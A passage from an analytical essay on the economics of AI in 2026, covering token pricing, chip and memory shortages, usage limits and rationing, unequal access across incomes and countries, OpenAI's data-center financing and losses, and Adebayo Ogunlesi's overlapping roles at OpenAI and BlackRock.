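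One reason is that they move to better models instead of buying last year's ability at this year's lower price. Gundlach and colleagues explain how the best performance can get more expensive while computing gets cheaper. If the price of running a model falls tenfold, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, reaching that score costs ten times as much as reaching the old score did. On the science exam, they linked roughly half of the progress among the most cost-effective models to higher spending.

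Much of the extra computing goes into reasoning. *OckBench* (2025) cites an Epoch AI finding that the outputs of reasoning models were growing about fivefold a year. At a constant price per token, that growth alone would make an answer cost five times as much after a year. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared models on several tests and found that reasoning accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost when a model used it. Raising the reasoning effort often improved accuracy only slightly, so customers can save money by reserving high effort for hard problems.

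Newer models can use fewer tokens than older ones. On Artificial Analysis' programming tests, GPT-6 Astra needed a third as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each token cost 2.5 times as much, so the cost of a task stayed about the same.

### The corporate bills of 2026

For a few months in early 2026, some companies treated a high AI bill as a sign of productive employees, a fashion called "tokenmaxxing". *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta held an internal competition that rewarded heavy use. In May, Altman said he was "excited to see what will happen with tokenmaxxing startups".

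By June he was calling the cost of tokens "a huge issue" for customers. Bills could be large even at low unit prices. Tom's Hardware reported that the team of Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw, had used 603 billion OpenAI tokens in a month at a cost of $1.3 million, or about $2.16 per million tokens.

*CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) cites figures from the finance company Ramp showing that the businesses most committed to AI spent around $7,500 per employee each month. These businesses are extreme cases, spending roughly 100 times what Anthropic's business customers spend on average for an employee who doesn't write code.

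Tokenmaxxing was also an accidental test of how people use AI without a meter. Employers paid the bill, while employees paid nothing and could win praise for using more. Amazon employees admitted giving agents unnecessary tasks to keep their place on an internal leaderboard, according to Tom's Hardware. This extra use was worth little and cost a lot, which is when a meter is useful. Amazon and Meta soon dropped their leaderboards, and Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month after an executive said the productivity gains weren't clear.

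Despite the complaints, customers as a group spent more. Anthropic's revenue for July to September was higher than for the whole first half of the year. Some of the new spending presumably went to useful work, and companies that limited waste may have used the savings to buy more of what helped them.

Altman expects use to keep climbing, and Tom's Hardware took his figures to imply that the average person might one day use 100 billion tokens a month. OpenAI's cheapest listed tokens are cached input for Luna, at one cent per million. At that price, 100 billion tokens would cost $1,000 a month, enough that most people would track their use closely.

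Sellers also need total spending to grow. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a calculation by the research firm Gartner that, at a 10% profit on each token, the industry's token use would have to grow at least 50,000-fold by 2030 to pay for its data centers. Sellers could instead charge more. In April, Tangermann expected business customers to face higher prices, and in June, Landymore suggested that tokens might never be cheaper than they were then, because companies were selling them at a loss to attract customers.

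So far, list prices have mostly fallen. OpenAI halved the token price of its Sol models in September and cut Astra's by 20% in November, though it also made its subscriptions less generous. The Microsoft paper predicts that competition and better chips will keep lowering the price of any given level of ability, but says scarce resources could limit how far it falls.

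## Who gets AI when computing power is scarce

A lower price per token helps only customers who can buy as much as they want at that price, and in 2026 many could not. In Rev's transcript of the summit, Altman warned that in a shortage, either OpenAI "can't sell it", the price rises and AI "kind of goes to rich people", or society decides centrally to use the limited supply "for this and not that". He thought such central decisions almost always go badly.

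Altman did not say who goes without AI when OpenAI "can't sell it". A company that has too little to sell and keeps its price the same has to choose between turning some customers away and giving each customer less. Such rationing was more common in 2026 than the steep prices he warned about. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly held or cut their token prices while limiting how much people could use.

### The shortage of chips and memory

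AI companies rent many of their chips by the hour, so rents are a good sign of how scarce compute is. A chip usually gets cheaper to rent as newer ones appear, but the rent for Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, rose in the winter of 2025–26. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase and described a "run on GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI). The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, found an even faster rise for Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. Digital Citizen reported that rents were still rising in the summer.

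| Chip | Source | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Blackwell | Tunguz | $2.75 (February 2026) | $4.08 (April 2026) |
| B200, a Blackwell chip | Digital Citizen | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) |

The three sources give different rents, partly because a chip costs more by the hour than on a long contract, but all show an increase. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for chip rentals and so has an interest in the subject, cites a median August price of $3.38 an hour for an H100 rented without a contract. It suggests that rents for newer chips could rise another 10% to 20% in 2027. These figures may understate the shortage, since customers can't rent chips at the listed price when they are sold out.

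Memory was also scarce. AI chips need large amounts of it, and the companies that make it also supply it for phones and laptops. SemiAnalysis found that demand for AI had pushed up the price of working memory and storage. By December, the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders took about half of the world's memory capacity, according to Android Authority.

In April, Tunguz linked the shortage to outages at Anthropic and canceled products at OpenAI, and cited a Bank of America forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2029. The forecast is consistent with Altman's view that OpenAI was on course to stay "capacity constrained", though a forecast that far ahead depends on how much AI people will want and how fast companies can add computing capacity.

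### Prices, limits and contracts

When a seller rations by price, compute goes to whoever will pay the most. The seller earns more and has a reason to add capacity, and buyers drop their least valuable uses. But a bid reflects the bidder's wealth as well as the value of the work, so a student may need an answer more than a bank does and still be outbid. The chip rental market worked this way in 2026, and chip owners gained the most from it.

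Most people experienced the computing shortage as a usage limit. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a weekly limit and a separate limit for each five-hour period. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, explains that the five-hour limit restricts short bursts of heavy work, and the weekly limit restricts steady heavy use. Limits like these favor light users, who rarely reach them and would otherwise wait behind people running agents all night. They also change how people work. Vonk, for example, schedules long agent jobs for just after the weekly reset.

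In May, Anthropic raised the weekly limit by 50% as a temporary promotion, which it extended several times. On 18 August it said that it hoped to make the increase permanent, but that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. Later that month it announced that the limit would be set permanently at 25% above the original from 14 September. Reece (2026), a software developer, had to read the announcement several times to see that it was bad news. Going from 150% to 125% of the original limit is a cut of 17%, as Anthropic acknowledged in its notice.

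A company can also stop taking customers. OpenAI closed its $200 ChatGPT plan to new subscribers on 10 September because of demand for GPT-6 Astra, according to *ChatGPT's $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* (Keverenge, 2026). Existing subscribers benefited because they did not have to share capacity with newcomers. For nearly three weeks, a new customer with $200 to spend could buy only the $100 plan. A price high enough to balance supply and demand would have let that person in.

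Large companies can avoid some of this by reserving capacity in advance. At the summit, Altman said big Indian companies had asked him how much capacity they could buy and how long they could reserve it. He said they had told him he could not leave the room until they had a deal. A reservation protects the buyer from higher prices and sudden limits. A company that locked in 1,000 H100s for a year at $1.70 an hour each, and ran them continuously, would have paid about $5.7 million less than one that signed at $2.35.

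Those contracts became harder for small companies to get. Tunguz reported that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three. A startup with enough money for 18 months can't safely promise to pay for 36, even if it can afford the hourly rate. Long contracts therefore favor companies with large reserves or good credit. They also leave fewer chips for other customers, who can't use a reserved chip even if the company renting it has little work for it.

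### The $200 plan and the September price tiers

OpenAI reopened the $200 plan on 30 September with the halved allowance described earlier. Existing subscribers were due to get the same allowance a month later. The new $500 plan included OpenAI's fastest service, according to *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said the lower allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models". This was partly right, because OpenAI had recently halved the developer price of its Sol models, so half as many dollars' worth of Sol was about the same number of tokens. But Astra's price had not yet fallen, so someone who relied on Astra would get only about half as much. OpenAI had closed the plan because of demand for Astra.

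Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, interpreted the change as a sign that computing power was scarce. The timing supports this, but a company losing money on heavy subscribers might have cut the allowance even if it had spare chips.

After subscribers complained, OpenAI doubled the limits on 29 October for the $100, $200 and $500 plans and for Business Premium, a plan for companies, McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*. For the $200 plan, doubling the halved allowance restored the old one, so long-standing subscribers never experienced the cut, while anyone on the $100 or $500 plan ended up better off.

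The reversal makes it hard to know how much the shortage limited OpenAI. The company may have found spare capacity, accepted lower profits or diverted computing power from other uses. The announcement did not mention the free or $20 plans.

### Companies as planners

Altman contrasted the market with central planning, but a company that sets usage limits is itself planning who gets what. In September, OpenAI decided to give people already on the $200 plan more Astra than people who wanted to join. In April, Tunguz quoted its finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that OpenAI was making "very tough trades" about projects it lacked the compute to pursue. OpenAI has to choose between a new product, a scientific project and faster answers for paying customers. It also gave 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, as it explained in *Ten advances in mathematics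 and theoretical computer science* (2026). That may be an excellent use of compute, but OpenAI was acting as a planner when it decided to give scientists better terms than, for example, nurses.

The usual argument against central planning, that the planner doesn't know how much each person needs something, also applies to AI companies that limit use. A weekly limit stops a doctoral student two days before a deadline just as it stops someone who is generating jokes. A price would show which of them was willing to pay more for another hour of use, though it would favor the richer one.

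Altman could reply that a customer who dislikes one company's limits can go to a competitor, while a government's decision binds everyone. That difference matters, but less so when every company is short of the same chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were in the late summer. Competition did restrain OpenAI in October, when it withdrew its cut after subscribers who could have left complained. People on the free plan have less influence because OpenAI loses little revenue when they leave.

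### Government approval in June

In June the US government decided who could use some of the most powerful models, which sounds like the outcome Altman feared. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported on 26 June that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would be open only to customers the Trump administration had approved, then about 20. The restriction applied to everyone who wanted to use the model during its preview, but not to ChatGPT's existing models. OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request, under an executive order that described developers' participation as voluntary.

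Anthropic had less choice because, two weeks earlier, an export-control order had barred foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company disabled both for all customers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again. It removed the remaining restrictions around the end of the month, ABC News reported on 1 July in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

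The government imposed these limits because it feared that attackers would use the models to break into computer networks, not because compute was short. With more chips, OpenAI could have raised its September allowances, but the government's list in June would not have grown. The episode therefore doesn't support Altman's claim that a shortage leads to central planning. It also shows that plentiful compute would not guarantee access.

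In April, Anthropic limited its newest model to roughly forty organizations, and Tunguz attributed such limits to both security and limited computing capacity. Outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor mattered, and a company short of chips has some reason to emphasize security.

The June approvals do support Altman's more general worry about officials choosing who gets AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company", with "No law. No process. No oversight." The security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of Fable, found no risks that other public models didn't share. OpenAI said that such approvals should not become "the long-term default". But security was at least a legitimate concern for a government to consider, whereas a company might ignore harm to people who are not its customers.

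### What free, $20 and $200 users can get

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to Constantin. In April it had more than 50 million paying subscribers, The Next Web (2026) reported. Even if that number has grown substantially since, the great majority of users pay nothing. Free users can ask questions, get help with homework and draft letters, but their access differs from that of paying users for longer work and the strongest models.

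| Customer | Monthly price | What the customer could use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Ordinary chats within OpenAI's limits, sometimes with ads |
| Plus | $20 | 20 to 100 GPT-5.4 coding messages every five hours (April) |
| Pro | $100 | 200 to 1,000 such messages, including a temporary doubling (April) |
| Pro | $200 | About $2,900 of GPT-6 Astra a month at developer prices (October), doubled on 29 October |
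| Large company | Depends on use | As much as its budget and contract allow, with capacity reserved in advance |

The April figures come from VentureBeat, and the October figure comes from SemiAnalysis tests of subscription plans. Without the temporary doubling, the $100 plan gave five times as much coding as the $20 plan for five times the price, so richer customers could buy more at the same rate. They also got things that the cheaper plans lacked. The fastest version of Astra came only with the $500 plan, and the AI vendor Yotta Labs listed Astra itself as part of the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans.

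Temporary increases in usage limits also favored paying users. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) covered the Pro, Max and Team plans and some Enterprise users, but not free users.

How much these differences favor the rich depends on the country. The $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year, about 3% of a typical American household's income before tax. That is a lot to spend on a hobby but little for a programmer who earns more by using it. In countries the World Bank classes as low-income, where average income is below about $1,100 per person a year, a $20-a-month plan would take more than a fifth of the average person's income.

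### What $10 million bought

The most expensive uses of AI cost far more than a $200 plan. By Altman's estimate, OpenAI used roughly $10 million of computing to prove that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe a moving fluid, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the details of the proof, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them.

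*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's count of about 130 billion output tokens for this problem and 300 billion for all the problems it tried in the same effort. At Astra's September price of $50 per million tokens, the 130 billion would have cost $6.5 million. That is reasonably close to Altman's figure, given that it leaves out the text the agents read and that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run. A subscriber using the full allowance of the $200 plan, as restored in October, would take about 93 years to use that much.

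OpenAI's money let it work faster. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with Claude and OpenAI's Codex before they had a breakthrough in mid-August. OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumors of such a result, and had its own proof in four days. It offered to acknowledge that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first, and said it had not seen their work before they published it. The two mathematicians' progress shows that experts could get a long way with tools sold to the public, but OpenAI could put far more agents on the problem once it decided to compete.

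No customer could have bought the same run at any price, because OpenAI had not released the model. OpenAI gave scarce compute to its own research, and customers probably lost little as a result. The company was earning about $2 billion a month in April, so $10 million was around half a percent of a month's revenue. Five days of computing for one proof can't explain why it closed the $200 plan later in September.

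A month after the proof, OpenAI published papers on 372 more open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress, an amount a university department could afford. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for at least one result, a new theorem about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues infer that this result took far more computing.

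### AI use by income and country

If Altman is right that a shortage would leave AI to the rich, income should already predict who uses it. It does, but free tiers make the gap smaller than paid plans alone would suggest. In a 2025 Pew survey of American teenagers, 62% of those in households earning at least $75,000 used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those in households earning less.

Differences between countries are larger. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the "Global South". The gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. Anthropic's economic research found in 2025 that a country with 1% more income per person tended to use Claude about 0.7% more per person. Under that pattern, a country ten times as rich would use about five times as much.

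ChatGPT may be spreading more evenly than Claude. A 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists found that ChatGPT use was growing fastest in low- and middle-income countries. However, fast growth is easier from a small base, and the number of users doesn't show how much each of them can do.

A shortage of compute is probably not the main cause of these gaps. A teenager in a poorer American household can use ChatGPT for free, as can most people in poor countries who have a phone and an internet connection. About 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and more data centers would not connect them. Language, schooling and the kind of work people do also affect how useful people find AI. Some AI products are unavailable even in rich countries. When OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, it did not offer them to Pro subscribers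 in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

### Whether more supply would reach poorer users

Altman's remedy was to "flood the market". Simple chats would need little of the new capacity. If all 1.2 billion of ChatGPT's weekly users had ten short chats a day with GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest model, the tokens would cost about $400 million a month at developer prices. Fewer than 70,000 people, or about one ChatGPT user in 17,000, would use tokens worth as much if they each used the full Astra allowance on a $200 plan. List prices are only a rough guide to the computing involved, but a small number of heavy users could absorb enough new capacity to transform the free tier.

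Companies also have good reason to serve heavy users first. By the estimates discussed earlier, Anthropic earned at least twice as much per unit of compute from metered customers as from subscribers, and free users bring in even less. A company with a new data center will usually sell the new capacity to businesses before it raises the limits for free users.

Price cuts reach poorer users more reliably than higher limits do. In July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by about 80% and the price of its mid-range model by 20%, but left the price of its most powerful model unchanged, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Chip rents were rising that year, so a shortage at the top of the market did not make basic AI expensive. Axios pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which suggests that poorer users depend on competition as well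 as supply, since a company without rivals could add data centers and still keep its prices high.

If AI ability keeps getting cheaper, people with little money will get each level of it some time after the rich do. For many purposes the delay is harmless. A clear explanation of a medical leaflet, for example, is just as useful a year later. But the delay matters when people compete. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord gains little from last year's model if the landlord's lawyers are using this year's, and a small company has the same problem when it defends its network against attackers with better AI.

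More data centers can also make access worse for a while, because they compete with phone makers for memory. IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise about 29% in 2026, Android Authority reported. IDC also expects shipments of phones priced under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Many people in poorer countries have no other computer, so the price of a phone may matter more to them than the price of tokens.

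## Who pays for the data centers, and Ogunlesi's two roles

When Altman told BlackRock's guests that the best course was "to just flood the market", he was in effect asking for capital. OpenAI loses money, so it can't pay for enough data centers from its own income, and it has to order them years before they produce any tokens to sell. Ogunlesi, who interviewed him, sits on OpenAI's board and heads a firm that invests in such projects.

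### Paying years in advance

OpenAI's plans for Pike County, Ohio, illustrate the delay. In August 2026 the company agreed to take up to about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, but only the first tenth, 800 megawatts, should be running by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). In the meantime, someone has to pay for the land, turbines, transformers and chips.

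Industry estimates in 2025 put the cost of one gigawatt of data center capacity, including chips, at very roughly $35 billion to $60 billion. Friar's figures imply that OpenAI earns about $10 billion a year in revenue from each gigawatt. If a gigawatt costs $50 billion, matching that cost takes five years of revenue, by which time many of the chips will be out of date. That is before OpenAI pays for electricity, staff or research.

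The $110 billion that Ogunlesi asked about on stage came from three companies. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Much of this money was promised for later. Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on conditions, such as OpenAI selling shares to the public before the end of 2028. Nvidia and SoftBank would each pay $10 billion in July and another $10 billion in October. That left about $35 billion to be paid at the start.

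Amazon and Nvidia are also OpenAI's suppliers. Nvidia sells it chips, and Amazon has a cloud-computing contract with it worth $138 billion over eight years, according to a Chinese report by 鲍 and 张, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Some of the money they invest will therefore come back to them as sales. OpenAI still gets computing power in return, but if OpenAI failed, Amazon and Nvidia would lose an investment and a large customer.

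### OpenAI's plans and its losses

OpenAI has given several figures for what it will spend on compute. In November 2025 Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a figure of $600 billion, and in July it raised its projection through 2030 to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. An investor presentation that month put the total at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The totals cover different periods and mix signed contracts with plans, so they don't show how much OpenAI would still owe if it stopped expanding.

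All of them are large compared with OpenAI's sales. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, compared with $2.50 in the second quarter. Including share-based pay, which the adjusted figure leaves out, the loss was $13.5 billion.

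Sales then stopped growing. OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's revenue projected over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027. To reach that, its sales that year would have to average more than double the November rate.

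The stall also weakens the claim that "compute is revenues". In September OpenAI still considered itself very short of computing power, 鲍 and 张 report. But insiders blamed the autumn slowdown on GPT-6.2's cool reception and on customers not increasing their spending, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). More data centers would not have fixed either problem. Two months is a short time, though, and OpenAI says its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

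OpenAI is not about to run out of money. It had about $130 billion on its balance sheet, a source told Forlini, and expected to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it took in. At that rate $130 billion would last almost three years, but the company plans to spend faster. Raising more money has become harder. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that in October the company cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to about $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments. In early December it was still struggling to fill the smaller round.

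### Where Stargate stands

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years. By late 2026 it had grown into a group of very large sites, most of them unfinished. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) describes the second Texas site, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (Epoch AI) describes the New Mexico site, and *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the Ohio campus.

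| Site | Who builds or owns it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe built it, and Oracle supplies the chips | Partly running; OpenAI was training a model there in March |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers | Under construction; permit for a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant in November |
| New Mexico | Oracle owns the chips | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, part of SoftBank | Leased in August; first 800 megawatts by 2028 |

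OpenAI rents most of this capacity. Other companies borrow the money, build the data centers and often own the chips, while OpenAI commits to using and paying for them. 鲍 and 张 report that Oracle alone has contracts to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts, most of which is still in development. Because these companies sometimes need financial support themselves, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase in Ohio with as much as $105 billion.

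In March OpenAI backed out of a data center expansion in Texas because of financing problems, Gizmodo reported. After several candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won in the November elections, the company discussed revising its expected capacity for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). The plans are most exposed in Texas, where Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa campaigned on pausing all data center permits until the state has new safeguards.

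### What a meter offers to investors

Pension funds and insurers have to make payments for decades, so they like assets with predictable income, such as a water company. Its customers will need water next year, each pays for what they use, and its income grows with the town. Lenders charge such a business less interest, so its owners can borrow most of the cost of new pipes. When Altman called intelligence "a utility like electricity or water", he was describing the kind of income that infrastructure funds look for.

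But customers usually pay OpenAI, rather than the data center's owner, for what they use, and many can leave at short notice. OpenAI typically owes its landlords and cloud suppliers a set amount under contracts that last for years. If customers use less, OpenAI's income falls but it still owes the same amount. OpenAI's shareholders bear the first losses, and the data centers' owners and lenders bear the next if OpenAI can't pay.

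Borrowing increases the owners' risk. In BlackRock's *Larry Fink Joins Leaders at the Energy and Innovation Summit* in July 2025, chief executive Larry Fink described the plan for the firm's AI infrastructure partnership. The partners would raise $30 billion themselves and then probably borrow another $100 billion. If they spent all $130 billion on data centers whose value later fell by 10%, they would lose $13 billion, or 43% of their own money. If the value fell by 23%, they would lose all of their own money, and the lenders would bear any further loss.

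How much an owner loses also depends on why the tenant stops paying. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more space, and in the tight market of 2026 the owner could probably find a new tenant quickly. If demand for AI as a whole fell short, every owner would be looking for tenants at once. The building and its power connection would keep some value, but the chips would lose value much faster.

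Some companies that build for OpenAI are already financially stretched. Oracle planned to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders, and in a single quarter CoreWeave spent $5.7 billion more than it took in, according to 鲍 and 张. On 4 December, when news came out that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive's difficult appearance before a Senate committee the previous day also contributed.

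A deeper problem with asking investors to flood the market is that lower prices help customers but make it harder for investors to get their money back. Investors profit only if use grows faster than prices fall. Telephone and internet companies made a similar bet in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Many of them went bankrupt, and the public had cheap internet capacity for years afterwards. Altman's promise of abundance could also come true while the investors he was addressing lose money.

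### The argument over a government backstop

If the losses were too large for investors to bear, taxpayers might have to cover some of them. OpenAI's leaders raised this possibility in November 2025. Friar said at a conference that she expected a federal "backstop" to help finance the company's data centers. Under such a guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, which makes the loans cheaper but leaves taxpayers with the risk.

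Altman made his remark separately, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had asked whether the government would insure AI companies as it does nuclear power plants. Altman answered that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort", given how large he expected AI's effect on the economy to be, but he didn't expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear plants. He was therefore making a prediction about a crisis, while Friar was talking about how to pay for construction.

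Both retracted or clarified their remarks within about a day. Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman posted that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. But he said the company had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. In a letter the month before, OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend an existing tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. So the company had given up on guarantees for its own data centers but still wanted public help with building costs.

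Gizmodo's article on the summit linked this episode to Altman's remark about the meter. It argued that calling intelligence a "utility" was a tacit admission that it would have to be subsidized by the government, "the way other utilities are".

The transcript doesn't support that reading. Altman used the word while explaining how customers would pay. The only government role he described a moment later was deciding who gets scarce compute, and he opposed it. American power companies also recover most of their costs from customers, although they get some tax breaks and public loans. Gizmodo had better grounds for worrying about a rescue. A government may rescue a company whose failure would bring down its suppliers and lenders, whatever the company has said about guarantees, and a rescue of OpenAI becomes more likely as its contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave and others grow. By July Altman was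 talking to the administration about a 5% government stake in OpenAI, according to Universal Asset Owners' *OpenAI Wants Washington on the Cap Table* (2026).

### Ogunlesi's positions and what BlackRock owns

Ogunlesi co-founded Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP) in 2006 and is its chairman and chief executive. BlackRock bought GIP in 2024 for about $12 billion, partly in its own shares, and Ogunlesi became a senior managing director and board member of BlackRock. On 14 January 2025 OpenAI announced that he was joining its board too, and the announcement listed his posts at GIP and BlackRock. He also belongs to the executive committee that runs BlackRock worldwide, according to a biography for California's public pension fund, CalPERS, in *A Discussion on Infrastructure*.

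BlackRock's infrastructure business had a large financial stake in data centers when Altman spoke. GIP and the investment firm KKR had owned CyrusOne, a data-center company, since 2022. In October 2025, GIP, the AI infrastructure partnership and MGX, an investment company from Abu Dhabi, agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion and expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2026. GIP was also buying power companies. In December 2025, GIP and Canada's national pension investor acquired the owner of Minnesota Power. In early March 2026, GIP and the Swedish firm EQT agreed to buy AES, which owns utilities in Indiana and Ohio and sells electricity to technology companies.

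These businesses would benefit from growing demand for AI whichever company won the most customers. Their partners include OpenAI's competitors and backers. Fink named Nvidia, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI as members of the AI partnership. MGX, another member, was one of Stargate's first investors.

BlackRock also invested in OpenAI directly. The funding round that Ogunlesi discussed on stage was still open to financial investors, and when it closed 20 days later, OpenAI (2026) named "affiliated funds of BlackRock" among the participants. Their share was probably small, since Axios reported that about two dozen institutions together put in the last $7 billion.

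### "We" on stage

Ogunlesi spoke for both OpenAI and BlackRock during the interview. In Rev's transcript, he uses "we" to mean OpenAI when he asks Altman about the artificial intelligence "that we are developing at OpenAI" and what "we" are spending the $110 billion on. He does so again later, when he says that "we're building our own chip" and asks whether Indian companies differ from the customers "we talk to" in the United States. But when Altman talks about training construction workers, Ogunlesi replies that "we at BlackRock share that view".

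The recording begins after the introductions, so it isn't clear whether anyone formally told the audience that Ogunlesi sits on OpenAI's board. He wasn't hiding it, and attentive listeners could have worked it out from the first of those questions. But they would not have learned from the conversation that BlackRock's funds might be about to invest in the company.

Some of Ogunlesi's questions were useful, such as what the money was for, what had gone wrong at Stargate, whether there would be enough electricity, and where the United States was most vulnerable. When Altman used technical terms, Ogunlesi asked him to explain them for the audience. On Stargate, Altman mentioned bad weather in Abilene and supply problems, but neither man mentioned the Texas expansion that OpenAI had just abandoned.

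Ogunlesi also didn't ask who would bear the loss if revenue didn't keep up with construction, or how investors would earn a return if intelligence became too cheap to meter. When Altman finished his case for flooding the market, Ogunlesi said "Yeah" and called Stargate a critical part of meeting the demand. An independent interviewer in front of a room full of investors would probably have asked about the risk at that point.

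### What the rules ask of a director

Friendly interviews are normal at corporate conferences, where the host wants its guests to enjoy themselves and its speakers to come back. Financiers also commonly sit on the boards of companies that need a lot of capital. In July OpenAI appointed two more, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). OpenAI is about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on infrastructure, so it has good reason to want a director who has financed such projects for twenty years.

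The law allows such ties but regulates the deals that result. OpenAI and BlackRock are both Delaware corporations, and each company's directors owe it loyalty. If BlackRock wants to finance OpenAI or rent it a data center, Ogunlesi has an interest on both sides, and those interests conflict because OpenAI should want a low price and BlackRock a high one. Delaware protects such a deal from legal challenge if the directors who have no stake in it know the relevant facts and approve it in good faith. Approval by disinterested shareholders, or proof that the terms were fair, can also protect it. In practice, a director in this position discloses the interest and stays out of the discussion and the vote. Ogunlesi also can't pass OpenAI's confidential plans to BlackRock colleagues who are buying data centers.

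These rules apply to transactions, so they offer little guidance on an interview. They are also designed for cases in which the two companies want different things, but on that stage OpenAI and BlackRock both wanted to convince the audience that demand for AI would keep growing. An investor who took the conversation for an independent examination of OpenAI's prospects would have reason to object. A sentence of disclosure at the start would have resolved most of that concern.

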